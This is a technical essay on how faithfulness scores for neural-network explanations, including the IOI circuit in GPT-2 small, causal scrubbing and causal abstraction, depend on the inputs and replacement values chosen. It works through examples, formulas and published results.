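# Which inputs an explanation of a neural network is tested on, and what the test then vouches for

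## What a faithfulness score measures and where input distributions enter it

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out how a trained neural network's components produce its outputs. A typical result is an explanation of how a small set of components produces one behaviour, with the rest of the network hardly mattering. Researchers test the explanation by disabling the components it leaves out and running the network on a set of inputs. A high faithfulness score means that the network still behaves much as it did with every component working. Researchers choose the inputs and, in most tests, a second set of inputs used to compute replacement values for the disabled components. The score is specific to those choices, but people who want to rely on the explanation, for example to argue that a system is safe to release, usually care about other inputs, such as next month's user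 traffic.

Much of this work concerns language models. A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to that token coming next. To get probabilities, the model raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum, so the difference between two logits determines the ratio of the two probabilities. A difference of 1 makes one token about 2.7 times as likely as the other, and a difference of 3 makes it about 20 times as likely. Most language models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position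 separately. The numbers that a head or an MLP outputs on a given input are its activation. Heads and MLPs add their outputs to a running sum, called the residual stream, which later layers take as input.

### One task in one small model

The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, and the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The model is tiny by present standards and the result is old, but researchers still use the task. It is one of the four tasks in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods by Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*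 (2026) also uses it, because success is easy to score and the prompts vary along controlled dimensions.

Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, such as "After B and A went to the PLACE, B gave an OBJECT to". They randomly filled in names from a list of 100 English first names, and places and objects from short hand-made lists, keeping only words that are a single token. A is the indirect object and B is the subject, who appears twice. The names come in the order ABBA or BABA, where the last A is the answer. The sentence about John, Mary and the flowers is a BABA prompt. The templates and the random filling define a distribution, which is a set of possible inputs and how often each occurs. This distribution is narrow, because no prompt is a question, mentions a third person, or includes the indirect object twice before the blank.

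Wang and colleagues measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Over 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small averaged 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. On a single prompt, a difference of 3.56 would make "Mary" about 35 times as likely as "John". Other tests of the same model on nominally the same task, each with its own prompts, give lower figures. Mueller and colleagues report 92% when the model has to produce the name as its top choice, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of 79.7%. How well the network performs the task therefore depends on the inputs and on what counts as success, even before any explanation is tested.

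The explanation was a circuit, a subset of the network's parts said to carry out one behaviour. This circuit has 26 of the network's 144 attention heads, and its algorithm is to find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. In the running example, some heads at the second "John" attend to (read from) the first "John" or the word after it, and so detect that the name is a repeat. S-Inhibition Heads carry this signal to the end of the sentence, where it turns attention away from "John". Name Mover Heads then attend to "Mary" and copy it, raising its logit. Wang and colleagues also found two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the logit of the right name, and eight heads that take over the copying only when the regular Name Movers are disabled. They did not intervene on the MLPs.

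### Patching and ablation

A head's activation does not reveal what the head is for, so researchers intervene on it. Activation patching replaces a component's activation with the one it produced on another input. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs of the model. For example, the "clean" prompt could be the flower sentence, and the "corrupted" prompt could be a version in which Mary buys the flowers, so that the answer becomes "John". The first run processes the clean prompt and stores the activations. The second processes the corrupted prompt and records the output. The third repeats the second, except that one head receives its stored activation from the clean run. If the output shifts toward "Mary", that head carries some of the information that separates the two prompts. Repeating the third run for every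 head shows which heads carry this information.

Patching also works in the other direction, with corrupted activations pasted into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this noising and the reverse denoising, and they warn that the two are not symmetric. If an output requires two heads to work together, noising finds both because breaking either one destroys the behaviour, but denoising finds neither because restoring one alone has no effect.

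In both directions patching detects only parts that respond to the difference between the two prompts. A head that contributes "the next word should be a name" has much the same activation on the clean and the corrupted version, and swapping one for the other changes little. Heimersheim and Nanda work through several corruptions of an IOI prompt that reads "John and Mary … John", and each one picks out something different:

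| Change to the prompt | What patching then locates |
|---|---|
| New names, same grammatical structure ("Alice and Bob … Alice") | Where the model represents the names themselves |
| Subject and indirect object trade roles ("John and Mary … Mary") | The identity and the position of the indirect object |
| A third name removes the repetition ("John and Mary … Alice") | Parts specific to IOI, such as those that detect a repeated name |
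| Three unrelated names ("Alice and Bob … Charlie") | All the parts that matter to the task |

Ablation aims only to remove the information that a part carries. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. Wang and colleagues tried this and got noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on the average activation as a fixed offset, in which case zero is as arbitrary as any other value. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over some set of inputs, which deletes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Resample ablation uses the activation from one other input, so it is activation patching used to delete information. It also keeps whatever the two inputs have in common.

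For IOI, the substitute values come from ABC prompts, which use the same templates with three unrelated names. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives the example "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for", which has no single right answer. Wang and colleagues did not average over the IOI prompts themselves because every IOI prompt repeats a name. A repeat-detecting head's average activation over those prompts would still indicate a repeat, so ablating the head to that value would have left part of the solution in place. They also computed each average within one template, so that each position always had the same grammatical role and averaging preserved the grammar.

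### The score

Once a researcher ablates everything outside a circuit, the circuit becomes something that one can run. An input goes in, only the circuit's parts respond to it normally, and logits come out. The usual faithfulness score compares this reduced model with the full one:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(everything ablated)) / (m(full model) − m(everything ablated))

Here m measures performance on the task, which for IOI is the average logit difference. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) used this form with mean ablation, and Mueller and colleagues chose it for their benchmark because it gives 0 and 1 a definite meaning. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers none of the performance lost to ablation, and a score of 1 means it has the same m as the full model. Marks and colleagues interpret the fully ablated model as having information about the task in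 general but none about the specific input.

The original IOI paper did not subtract that floor. Its circuit came within 0.46 of the full model's logit difference of 3.56, so it reached about 3.10, or 87%. Suppose the model with everything ablated has a logit difference of 0.20 (an invented figure). The normalised score is then (3.10 − 0.20) / (3.56 − 0.20) = 2.90 / 3.36, or 0.86. Now suppose a second circuit, which omits the two heads that lower the right name's logit, reaches 4.20. Its score is (4.20 − 0.20) / 3.36, or 1.19.

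A score of 1.19 means that the circuit favours "Mary" more strongly than the network does, which is a mismatch of the same kind as a score of 0.81. Overshoots can be much larger. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) tested circuits for garden-path sentences, whose openings invite a misreading, and obtained 0.20 for one type of sentence and 3.48 for another. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can look like a full recovery, which they call an unsolved problem. A partial remedy is to replace the logit difference with the KL divergence, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) does. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution over outputs is from another and is zero only when the two are identical, but it also reflects changes in the output that are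 unrelated to the task. Mueller and colleagues keep the ratio and add a second metric, which scores circuits of many sizes by how far the ratio is from 1 and so counts overshoot as error.

A circuit can score near 1 and still omit part of the mechanism, even on the prompts used to score it. Wang and colleagues built a naive circuit without the negative and backup heads, and it came within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, closer than their own 26-head circuit did. Its weakness appeared only when they knocked out the same heads from both the circuit and the full model, and the full model often still did the task because of its backup heads while the naive circuit did not. The 26-head circuit also failed this test when a greedy search chose the most damaging set of heads, with gaps of up to 3.09 from the full model. Wang and colleagues therefore treated faithfulness as one criterion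 among several, which seems right, though later papers have often given it the most prominence. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test that simultaneously makes every activation swap that should be harmless if the explanation is correct. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) used mean ablation instead because its circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing.

### The inputs behind the number

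The inputs over which m is averaged form the scoring distribution, which can be as small as one prompt. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) extracts a circuit for the single prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", then one for each of 15 further prompts. Of those 15 circuits, 14 reach a faithfulness of at least 0.95 with 50 neurons or fewer, but each score describes only one prompt. The scoring distribution can also differ from the inputs on which the researchers found the circuit, which makes the test harder. Marks and colleagues scored their circuits on held-out sentences but exempted the network's first layers, reasoning that early parts mostly handle specific words and the held-out sentences contained different words. That is reasonable for their purpose, but the score therefore does not cover whether the early part of the circuit would carry over to new vocabulary.

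The replacement distribution supplies the substitute values, which affect both the circuit's output and the floor in the formula. Changing the floor alone can noticeably change the score. If the substitutes are ABC averages, nothing in the fully ablated model favours either name, so its logit difference should be near zero. If they come instead from prompts in which John and Mary have traded roles, the fully ablated model reproduces its answer to the other prompt, and its logit difference should be around −3.56. A circuit output of 3.10 then gives 6.66 / 7.12, or 0.94, compared with 0.87 for a floor of zero, though in practice the circuit's output would change as well. Mueller and colleagues argue that the counterfactual input largely defines the task, because with a random name as the substitute, the circuit has to rank the right name above a random one, which is a different problem from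 producing the right name.

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), the averages that replace the ablated parts come from the same dataset over which the score is computed. The score therefore doesn't test anything that is constant across that dataset. If a dataset for studying subject-verb agreement contained only sentences with plural subjects, the average activations would encode that the subject is plural. The fully ablated model would then predict "are" nearly as often as the full model does, and the denominator of the score would shrink towards zero. A sensible dataset mixes singular and plural subjects, but the same problem arises, less visibly, with every property that nobody thought to vary. A faithfulness score is always relative to both the scoring distribution and the replacement distribution, which together make up the reference distribution.

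Researchers who explain predictions by input features met this problem earlier, as the choice of a baseline. A Shapley value credits a feature with the average change in the model's output when that feature joins a group of features already present. Most models cannot run with features missing, so these methods need a convention for what "missing" means, as *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) explains. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists options including all zeros, the dataset average and random draws, and concludes that the choice heavily influences the result and that a neutral baseline may not exist. *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020) points out that with a baseline of zeros, a feature whose actual value is zero can never receive credit. If a loan model codes "no previous default" as 0, the explanation gives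 that fact no credit, however much the model relies on it. Missing values can instead be drawn from data, either regardless of the remaining features or conditional on them, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) treats these two conventions and the fixed baseline as defining three different Shapley values. Hase, Xie and Bansal, in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, show that if the model never saw the replacement in training, as with a special token for a blanked-out word, both the output and the explanation depend largely on accidents such as the random starting weights. The problem remains unsettled, and *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) again finds fixed-baseline values highly sensitive to the reference point. Ablation inside a network raises the same question for activations.

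A faithfulness score depends on whether one averages over prompts before or after dividing by the full model's result. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4.0 and 0.5 on two prompts, the circuit has 3.0 and 1.0, and the floor is zero. Averaging first gives 2.0 / 2.25, or 0.89. Dividing first gives the mean of 0.75 and 2.0, or 1.38. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* averages first, while *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), which pairs each prompt with a randomly chosen counterfactual one, divides first. Miller and colleagues found that this choice and several other details of the method change the IOI circuit's score. Under either procedure, errors in opposite directions can cancel. A circuit that scores 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the other half averages a perfect 1, provided that the full model does equally well on all of them. The average also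 weights each kind of prompt by its frequency, so a circuit that fails completely on one prompt in a thousand and matches the network on the rest scores about 0.999.

The formula does not include the target distribution, which is the set of inputs that someone's claim is about. The evidence for "This circuit explains how GPT-2 small finds the indirect object" comes from 15 templates, which also supplied the substitute values, though the claim sounds as if it is about English sentences. Heimersheim and Nanda are explicit that patching results do not describe behaviour outside the prompt distributions used. Wang and colleagues showed that a small change can take a prompt outside the tested distribution. Since the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two halves of the prompt, so that both names appeared twice. No prompts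 of this kind were used to measure the 87%. On the new prompts, the full model's average logit difference fell to 1.23, and it gave the wrong name a higher logit 23.4% of the time, against 0.7% on the ordinary prompts. A control sentence that repeated John's name did not hurt performance, so the extra length was not the cause. The circuit had suggested the attack, which counts in its favour. But the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern that the templates never produce, and Wang and colleagues said that their analysis did not cover it.

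## What causal scrubbing and causal abstraction claim about their dataset

For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues had to judge which replacement values were fair. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research tried to take most of that judgement out of the test in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing* (2022). They objected that researchers designed each ablation ad hoc, and that ablations show which parts of a network matter but not what information those parts carry. In causal scrubbing, a researcher writes the explanation down formally, and an algorithm derives from it the swaps that should be harmless if the explanation is correct. The scored inputs and the replacement values both come from one dataset, so the scoring distribution and the replacement distribution are the same.

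### The algorithm

Causal scrubbing starts with a dataset D and a function f that assigns a number to every input. The behaviour to explain is the average of f over D. Usually f is the network's loss, a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to the right answer. The right answer (the label) counts as part of the input. A researcher who uses the loss as f is explaining why the network does well on D on average, which is less than explaining each of its outputs.

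The explanation, which Chan and colleagues call a hypothesis, has three components:

- G, the network written out as a graph of computations. Researchers may rewrite the network, for example by splitting a sum into its terms, as long as f keeps the same value on every input.
- I, a smaller graph whose nodes are features that a person can understand.
- c, a correspondence that pairs each node of I with a node of G. Under the hypothesis, any part of G without a partner in I is unimportant.

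The correspondence pairs a feature such as "the first number is greater than 3" with a part of the network, but doesn't specify which activation stands for yes and which for no.

In one of Chan and colleagues' toy examples, an input is three numbers and a label. Under the hypothesis, part A of the network checks whether the first number exceeds 3, part B does the same for the second number, a later part combines the two checks, and part C is irrelevant. Take the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4). Both first numbers exceed 3, so A's activation on the second input should serve just as well for the first. B's should not, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not. C's activation can come from any input at all. The full algorithm applies this reasoning recursively:

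1. Draw a reference input from D.
2. Start at the output and consider the parts that feed into it. For each part that has a partner in I, draw another input from D, at random from those that have the same value of the partner feature as the reference.
3. For the parts that have no partner, draw one input from D without any restriction and take their activations from it.
4. Treat each input from step 2 as the new reference for its part of the network, and repeat the procedure one level further down until it reaches the raw inputs.
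5. Compute the output from this mixture and record f. Repeat with new reference inputs and average the results.

By the end, different paths through the network have processed different inputs. In the toy example, A might get its first number, 8, from (8, 0, 4) and its second and third numbers from another input, because only the first is supposed to matter to A.

Chan and colleagues replace a part's activations with ones from randomly chosen inputs, instead of zeros or averages, because they take "this part doesn't matter" to mean only that it makes no difference which input the activations came from. The network may still depend on the activations having their usual spread of values. Chan and colleagues imagine a network trained to cope with missing parts, which normally uses one part, M2, and falls back on another, M3, when M2 outputs zero. If M2's average activation is zero, setting M2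 to its average triggers the fallback, and M2 looks useless. An activation from another input keeps M2 active but wrong, so performance drops, which correctly shows that the network uses M2.

The score is the percentage of loss recovered, which has the same form as the normalised faithfulness score but takes shuffled labels as its floor:

loss recovered = (L(shuffled) − L(scrubbed)) / (L(shuffled) − L(network))

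L(network) is the network's average loss before any swaps, L(scrubbed) is its average loss after all the swaps, and L(shuffled) is the loss when the network's outputs are randomly paired with the labels of other inputs. Chan and colleagues call the percentage an arithmetic aid that doesn't have much meaning as a fraction, and Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, later expressed further doubts about its meaning.

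### How D determines the test

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* proves two results about the inputs that the algorithm draws. First, the inputs to each node of I have the same joint distribution as they would if all of I ran on a single input drawn from D. In the toy example, suppose both numbers exceed 3 in 40% of D. The node that combines the two checks then also receives "yes" and "yes" in 40% of the scrubbed runs, even though the two answers now come from different inputs.

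The proof relies on the fact that if we draw one input from D, then draw a second from the inputs in D that share its value of some feature, the second input also has distribution D. This is true because each feature value comes up as often as it does in D and, given the value, each input comes up at its normal rate. The same argument applies at every level of the recursion.

The second result is that the scrubbed inputs as a whole follow the maximum-entropy distribution that satisfies the first result. Entropy measures randomness, so this is the most random way to combine inputs that still preserves every relationship in the explanation. Anything the explanation does not require to vary together varies independently. Once the researcher has fixed f, D and the explanation, the only remaining question is whether unimportant parts share a draw, which the layout of the graphs determines.

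The guarantee covers the features in I but not the network's activations. A head may receive a mixture of activations that no single input in D would produce, even though each combination of features is familiar. Chan and colleagues say they want the mixed inputs to stay "somewhat reasonable" but are not sure which correlations this requires.

Step 2 also means that a claim is testable only if D contains matching inputs. If no other input in D has the same value of a feature as the reference, the algorithm can only draw the reference itself, and the swap changes nothing. A researcher could therefore pass the test by naming a feature so detailed that every input has its own value. Inputs missing from D have no effect on the score, either as references or as replacements. For example, if a network has a special rule for strings that begin with ten closing brackets, but D has no such strings,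 omitting the rule from an explanation doesn't lower its score.

### Brackets and repeated words

Chan and colleagues tried the method on a small transformer, with three layers of two attention heads each, that classifies strings of up to 40 brackets as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires as many opening as closing brackets, and the nesting test requires that, reading from right to left, the opening brackets never outnumber the closing ones. Based on earlier work, they believed that two heads output the result of the count test and a third outputs the result of the nesting test.

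Each trial of this first hypothesis uses five strings. The reference supplies the label, and the network never processes it. Each of the two count heads runs on its own string that agrees with the reference on the count test, the nesting head runs on a string that agrees on the nesting test, and everything else runs on a random string. Chan and colleagues then made the explanation more accurate or more detailed, with 2,000 scrubbed runs for each version:

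| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The network itself, with no swaps | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Two heads report the count test and one the nesting test | 0.52 | 88% |
| The count heads also check that the first bracket is an opening one | 0.30 | 93% |
| In addition, the count heads rely on a first-layer head that encodes the proportion of opening brackets | 0.53 | 88% |
| Instead, the nesting head combines a separate check at each position | 0.68 | 84% |
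| Both of these details at once | 1.22 | 72% |
| Shuffled labels | 4.30 | 0% |

The scores fall as the explanation specifies more of the mechanism, because each added claim permits more swaps. Chan and colleagues concluded that their high-level explanation held up well but their detailed one still missed important pieces.

The absolute scores make the explanations look better than they are. The network is extremely confident, so shuffled labels give it a very high loss, which stretches the scale. About 26% of the strings are balanced. A predictor that ignored the brackets and always gave "balanced" a probability of 26% would have a loss of about 0.57 in the usual natural-log units and score 87%. The most detailed explanation has about twice that loss. It captures something, since it classifies 82% of strings correctly, against 74% for always answering "unbalanced", but its confident errors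 add a lot to the loss. In another check, Chan and colleagues replaced the first-layer head's output with its output on random strings. This should have ruined the part of the explanation that depends on that head, but the score fell only from 88% to 84%.

All of these figures are for random strings. The network's training data also included strings of odd length and tricky strings that other models got wrong. Chan and colleagues left these out of D because the network is 99.99% accurate on the random strings but does poorly on the tricky ones. They acknowledged that its predictions on harder strings may need a subtly different explanation.

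In the second study, Chan and colleagues tested the standard account of induction heads, which continue a sequence that has appeared before. If "Dursley" consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", then a second "urs" should make the network predict "ley". On this account, a first-layer head marks each position with the token just before it. At the second "urs", the induction head attends to the position marked "urs", which holds the first "ley", and copies that token. The test used a two-layer model without MLPs and text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

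The causal scrubbing study of induction heads used only part of the text. It listed the tokens for which the rule "whatever followed this token before will follow it again" tends to improve on a prediction from the current token alone. It then kept every example whose last token was on the list, whether or not induction worked in that example. The loss on these examples was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads' outputs came from a different text. An explanation's score in this study is the share of that 0.053 gap that it recovers.

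The standard account recovered 35%. When each claim was tested alone, the weakest was the one about what the induction head searches for, at 51%. The claim about how positions get their marks scored 79%, and the claim about what the head copies scored 90%. Chan and colleagues raised the whole account's score to 86% by letting the search use the last three tokens and allowing for the typical behaviour of the other first-layer heads, some of which mostly attend to copies of the current token. They raised it to 89% by also allowing for the marking head's odd behaviour around curly quotation marks and after "a" or "an".

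The 35% score here and the 88% score for the brackets are not on the same scale. The standard account of induction left about 0.034 of loss unexplained. It would have looked nearly complete against a shuffled-label baseline, which would be far above 0.213. Filtering the text also limits the claim. Chan and colleagues point out that testing an explanation on a subset of a dataset is equivalent to testing, on the whole dataset, an explanation that applies only to that subset. The 86% therefore applies only to tokens on the list. These heads also seem to do "soft" induction, in which an earlier pair of tokens makes similar pairs more likely. The examples in D determine whether this counts as induction that an explanation has to account for.

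### Features that coincide in D

The initial bracket explanation omitted the check on the first bracket and still recovered 88%. Chan and colleagues noted that someone with only that result would not have known anything was missing. Causal scrubbing doesn't clearly penalise a wrong feature that is highly correlated with the right one in the dataset D.

Suppose each input in D has two yes/no properties, x1 and x2. Each property is true for half of the inputs, and the two disagree on a fraction e of them. The network outputs x2, which is always the right answer, so its loss, measured as the error rate, is zero. A researcher explains the network as outputting x1.

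Scrubbing takes a reference input, draws another input with the same x1, and compares the network's output on the second with the right answer for the first. The comparison is between the x2 values of two inputs that share x1. These values differ if exactly one of the two inputs comes from the fraction on which x1 and x2 disagree, which has probability 2e(1 − e). With shuffled labels the error rate is 1/2, and the network's own error rate is zero. The false explanation therefore recovers

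(1/2 − 2e(1 − e)) / (1/2) = 1 − 4e(1 − e) = (1 − 2e)²

| Share of D on which x1 and x2 disagree | Scrubbed error rate | Loss recovered by the false explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 96% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0% |

At e = 0, the false explanation scores 100%, and drawing more samples from D does not expose the error. At e = 0.01, a researcher would see 96% and might reasonably attribute the missing 4% to details. The same explanation would score 0% on the target distribution if x1 and x2 are unrelated there. To catch the error, the researcher has to add inputs on which the two properties disagree, which usually requires having already thought of x2.

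The formula also gives 100% at e = 1, where x2 is always the opposite of x1. The correspondence includes no translation, so causal scrubbing tests only whether the explanation groups the inputs correctly, and "x1 is true" and "x1 is false" divide D into the same two groups.

### Gains that hide losses

So far, the swaps could only worsen the network's performance. But if the network makes errors, some swaps will correct them, and those gains can cancel the losses from other swaps in the average.

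The same network, which outputs x2, can also be tested on a task where the right answer is x1. It is then wrong whenever the two properties disagree, so its error rate is e. The false explanation is again that it outputs x1. Scrubbing replaces each input with another that has the same x1, and the network's output on that input differs from x1 with probability e. The real network's errors all fall on the inputs where x1 and x2 disagree, while the scrubbed network is equally likely to be wrong on any input in D. Because both have an average error rate of e, the false explanation recovers 100% for any e below one half.

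For any network, the hypothesis "the network outputs the right answer" recovers 100% of the loss, because the algorithm then exchanges inputs only with others that have the same label. Chan and colleagues include this case in the bracket study as a trivial hypothesis that marks the top of the scale. The perfect score does little harm if the network is 99.99% accurate, but if it is wrong on 10% of inputs, the score would hide the cases that a safety reviewer would want to know about. Comparing losses input by input would expose the problem, but comparing the overall distributions of losses before and after the exchanges would not, because both contain the same fraction of errors. Chan and colleagues similarly say that an incremental change, such as using the KL divergence between distributions of performance, won't fix the problem of false hypotheses that make correct predictions.

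Chan and colleagues describe other ways to get the same result. An explanation can seem complete because it omits helpful and harmful parts of equal strength, a problem that Heimersheim and Nanda raised for circuits. Chan and colleagues expect this to be rare when f is the loss on the training distribution, since training tends not to produce parts that only do harm there. It is a bigger worry for a hand-picked dataset. If D contains only inputs on which a rule of thumb applies, the parts that suppress the rule on other inputs look purely harmful.

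The most extreme case is an artificial game in which the network receives a number and has to guess the last bit of its hash, a scrambled code that it can't compute. In half of the games, the easy ones, a right answer scores 2 points and a wrong one −1. In the hard ones, the scores are 10 and −20. "I don't know" always scores zero. The best policy is to guess in easy games, for an average of 0.5, and to say "I don't know" in hard ones, so the network averages 0.25 overall. Suppose an explanation claims that the network outputs its guess in easy games and the correct answer in hard ones, which is absurd because the network can't compute the correct answer. For a hard game with the answer 1, the algorithm draws another input for which the explanation also gives 1. Half the time that is an easy game in which the network guesses 1, which scores 10 in the hard game. The other half of the time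 it is a hard game in which the network says "I don't know", which scores zero. The scrubbed network therefore averages 5 in hard games and 0.25 in easy ones, or about 2.6 overall. This is more than ten times the real figure, because the explanation used the correct answers to select the inputs.

In one version of the nesting explanation in the bracket study, Chan and colleagues split the nesting head's input at each position into several terms and drew them from separate strings. This version was more specific than the one before it, so its score should have fallen. Instead it rose from 77% to 84%, because mixing terms from different strings washed out stray signals that would have pushed the network towards "unbalanced". Chan and colleagues judged the gain illegitimate.

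As a remedy, they propose an adversary who tries to add structure to the explanation, so that each swap must respect both the original explanation and the addition. If an addition changes the score considerably, the original left out something important. In the hash game, the adversary could require each swap to keep the difficulty the same. Hard games would then swap only with hard games, the network would output "I don't know" in all of them, and the average would drop back to 0.25. In the bracket study, the adversary could require the terms to be drawn together, which would return the score to 77%.

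However, the adversary can only use inputs from D. If x1 and x2 always agree in D, requiring swaps to preserve x2 as well rules out nothing, so the score doesn't change. The adversary also can't use the average loss to expose the explanation "the network outputs the right answer", because that average stays the same however finely the adversary divides the inputs. Chan and colleagues list a further open problem, which arises when the adversary wants to rewrite the network's graph in a way that is incompatible with the original explanation. Neither they nor the Alignment Research Center, which had worked on much the same question, knew how to combine the two. Chan and colleagues suspect that no efficient procedure can reject every false explanation. In a footnote, they recommend also checking an interpretation in other ways, such as using it to predict behaviour outside the distribution or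 to construct adversarial examples.

### Causal abstraction

Another line of work treats both the network and the explanation as causal models and tests whether interventions on them have matching effects. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) gives the most general version and restates many interpretability methods in its terms, including causal scrubbing. The basic operation is the interchange intervention, which patches activations from a run on a source input into a run on a base input. The researcher makes the corresponding intervention on the algorithm that is supposed to describe the network, using the same base and source, and compares the two outputs.

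The worked example is a task with four shapes in two pairs. The answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm computes whether the first pair matches, whether the second pair matches, and whether those two results are equal. The base input is a pentagon, a pentagon, a triangle and a square. Its first pair matches and its second doesn't, so the answer is "false". The source is an input whose second pair matches. Replacing the base's result for the second pair with the source's changes the algorithm's answer to "true". The network's answer should change too when the corresponding neurons are given their values from the source.

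Causal scrubbing replaces a value with one that should mean the same thing, and tests whether the average behaviour stays the same. An interchange intervention can insert a value that means something different, and tests whether the output changes as the high-level model predicts. Geiger and colleagues point out that causal scrubbing never intervenes on the high-level model and uses it only to choose replacement inputs.

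Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of interventions for which the network and the algorithm give the same output. In the x1/x2 example, suppose the algorithm has an intermediate variable that holds x1, and this variable is paired with the part of the network that holds x2. After the swap, the network outputs the source's x2 and the algorithm outputs the source's x1, so they agree on a proportion 1 − e of the pairs. This measure doesn't depend on the right answer, so gains cannot cancel losses. If the right answer is x1 and e = 0.3, the false explanation scores 100% under causal scrubbing but 70% under interchange intervention accuracy. The accuracy rises to 99% when e = 0.01 and 100% when e = 0. In that last case x1 and x2 never differ on the inputs tested, so neither method can detect that the explanation is false.

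The accuracy is an average over a probability distribution P, which the researcher has to choose. P covers both the interventions and the base and source inputs they are made on, so it serves as the reference distribution. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand to follow the algorithm. With three shapes and four positions, there are only 81 possible inputs and 6,561 pairs of base and source, so they could check every case. The explanation holds exactly for that network, regardless of how often each input occurs. GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which allows roughly 10^94 possible texts of 20 tokens, so any feasible test has to sample.

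For explanations that hold only approximately, Geiger and colleagues leave three choices open: how to measure the similarity of two outcomes, which distribution to draw interventions from, and how to summarise the results. They treat causal scrubbing as one setting of these choices, but their version differs slightly from the original. They score each run by whether the outputs are equal, whereas Chan and colleagues compared average losses. They also draw replacements from the set of all possible inputs, without mentioning a dataset. This second change is large for a language model, because most possible strings of tokens are gibberish, and drawing replacements from them would test something quite different from drawing replacements from web pages.

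Geiger and colleagues cite an earlier proposal by Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern to take the largest discrepancy over all the interventions under consideration instead of the average. On that measure, the false explanation in the x1/x2 example fails if the test includes even one source on which the properties disagree, however rare such inputs are in the distribution. This measure seems closer to what a safety claim about attackers needs. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require perfectly faithful explanations for some domains of input and not for others, but they don't say how to pick those domains. The maximum over a sample is only a lower bound on the true worst case, which is why a later study of circuits searched for the inputs with the largest discrepancies instead of relying on random draws.

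## Experiments that change the replacement values

Causal scrubbing takes its replacement values from the dataset that it scores, but most circuit studies leave the choice to the researcher. Miller and colleagues measured how much the choice matters. They took circuits that other researchers had published, kept the circuits fixed and varied only the test. In their account, six choices define an ablation:

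| Choice | Options | The original IOI test |
|---|---|---|
| How finely to divide the network | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, learned features | Attention heads |
| What to ablate | Nodes, edges, or whole paths from input to output | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, another input's activation | Average over ABC prompts |
| Token positions | All of them, or only some | Specific positions |
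| Direction | Damage a clean run, or repair a corrupted one | Damage a clean run |
| Which set to change | The circuit, or everything outside it | Everything outside it |

Ablating a node, which is a whole component such as a head, changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating an edge changes only what one later component receives. Miller and colleagues compared seven published studies and found that no two made the same six choices.

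### One circuit, many scores

Wang and colleagues specified the IOI circuit as a set of edges but scored it by ablating nodes. A node test leaves all connections between the circuit's heads intact, including those the circuit omits. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score rose well above 100%. This overshoot is a problem because the edge test matches the original claim most closely.

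Other changes lowered the score. It fell when each replacement came from a single ABC prompt instead of an average, though the drop was clear only in the node test and was not statistically significant in the edge test. It also fell consistently when Miller and colleagues ignored the circuit's token positions. Across reasonable versions of the test, scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%, compared with the published 87%. A score below 0% means that the circuit scored the wrong name above the right one. Miller and colleagues argue that such results would have made Wang and colleagues trust their circuit much less and perhaps include different edges.

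Smaller details also changed the score in the original node test. Prompts in BABA order scored higher than prompts in ABBA order. The score rose steadily as the ABC average covered more prompts (the original average used about seven per template). Dividing the circuit's result by the full model's on each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first. Some individual prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the full model barely preferred either name on them. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 and the circuit's is 3, the ratio is 30,000%.

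Even with every setting fixed, the scores of the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts. Miller and colleagues recommend evaluating the worst case as well as the average.

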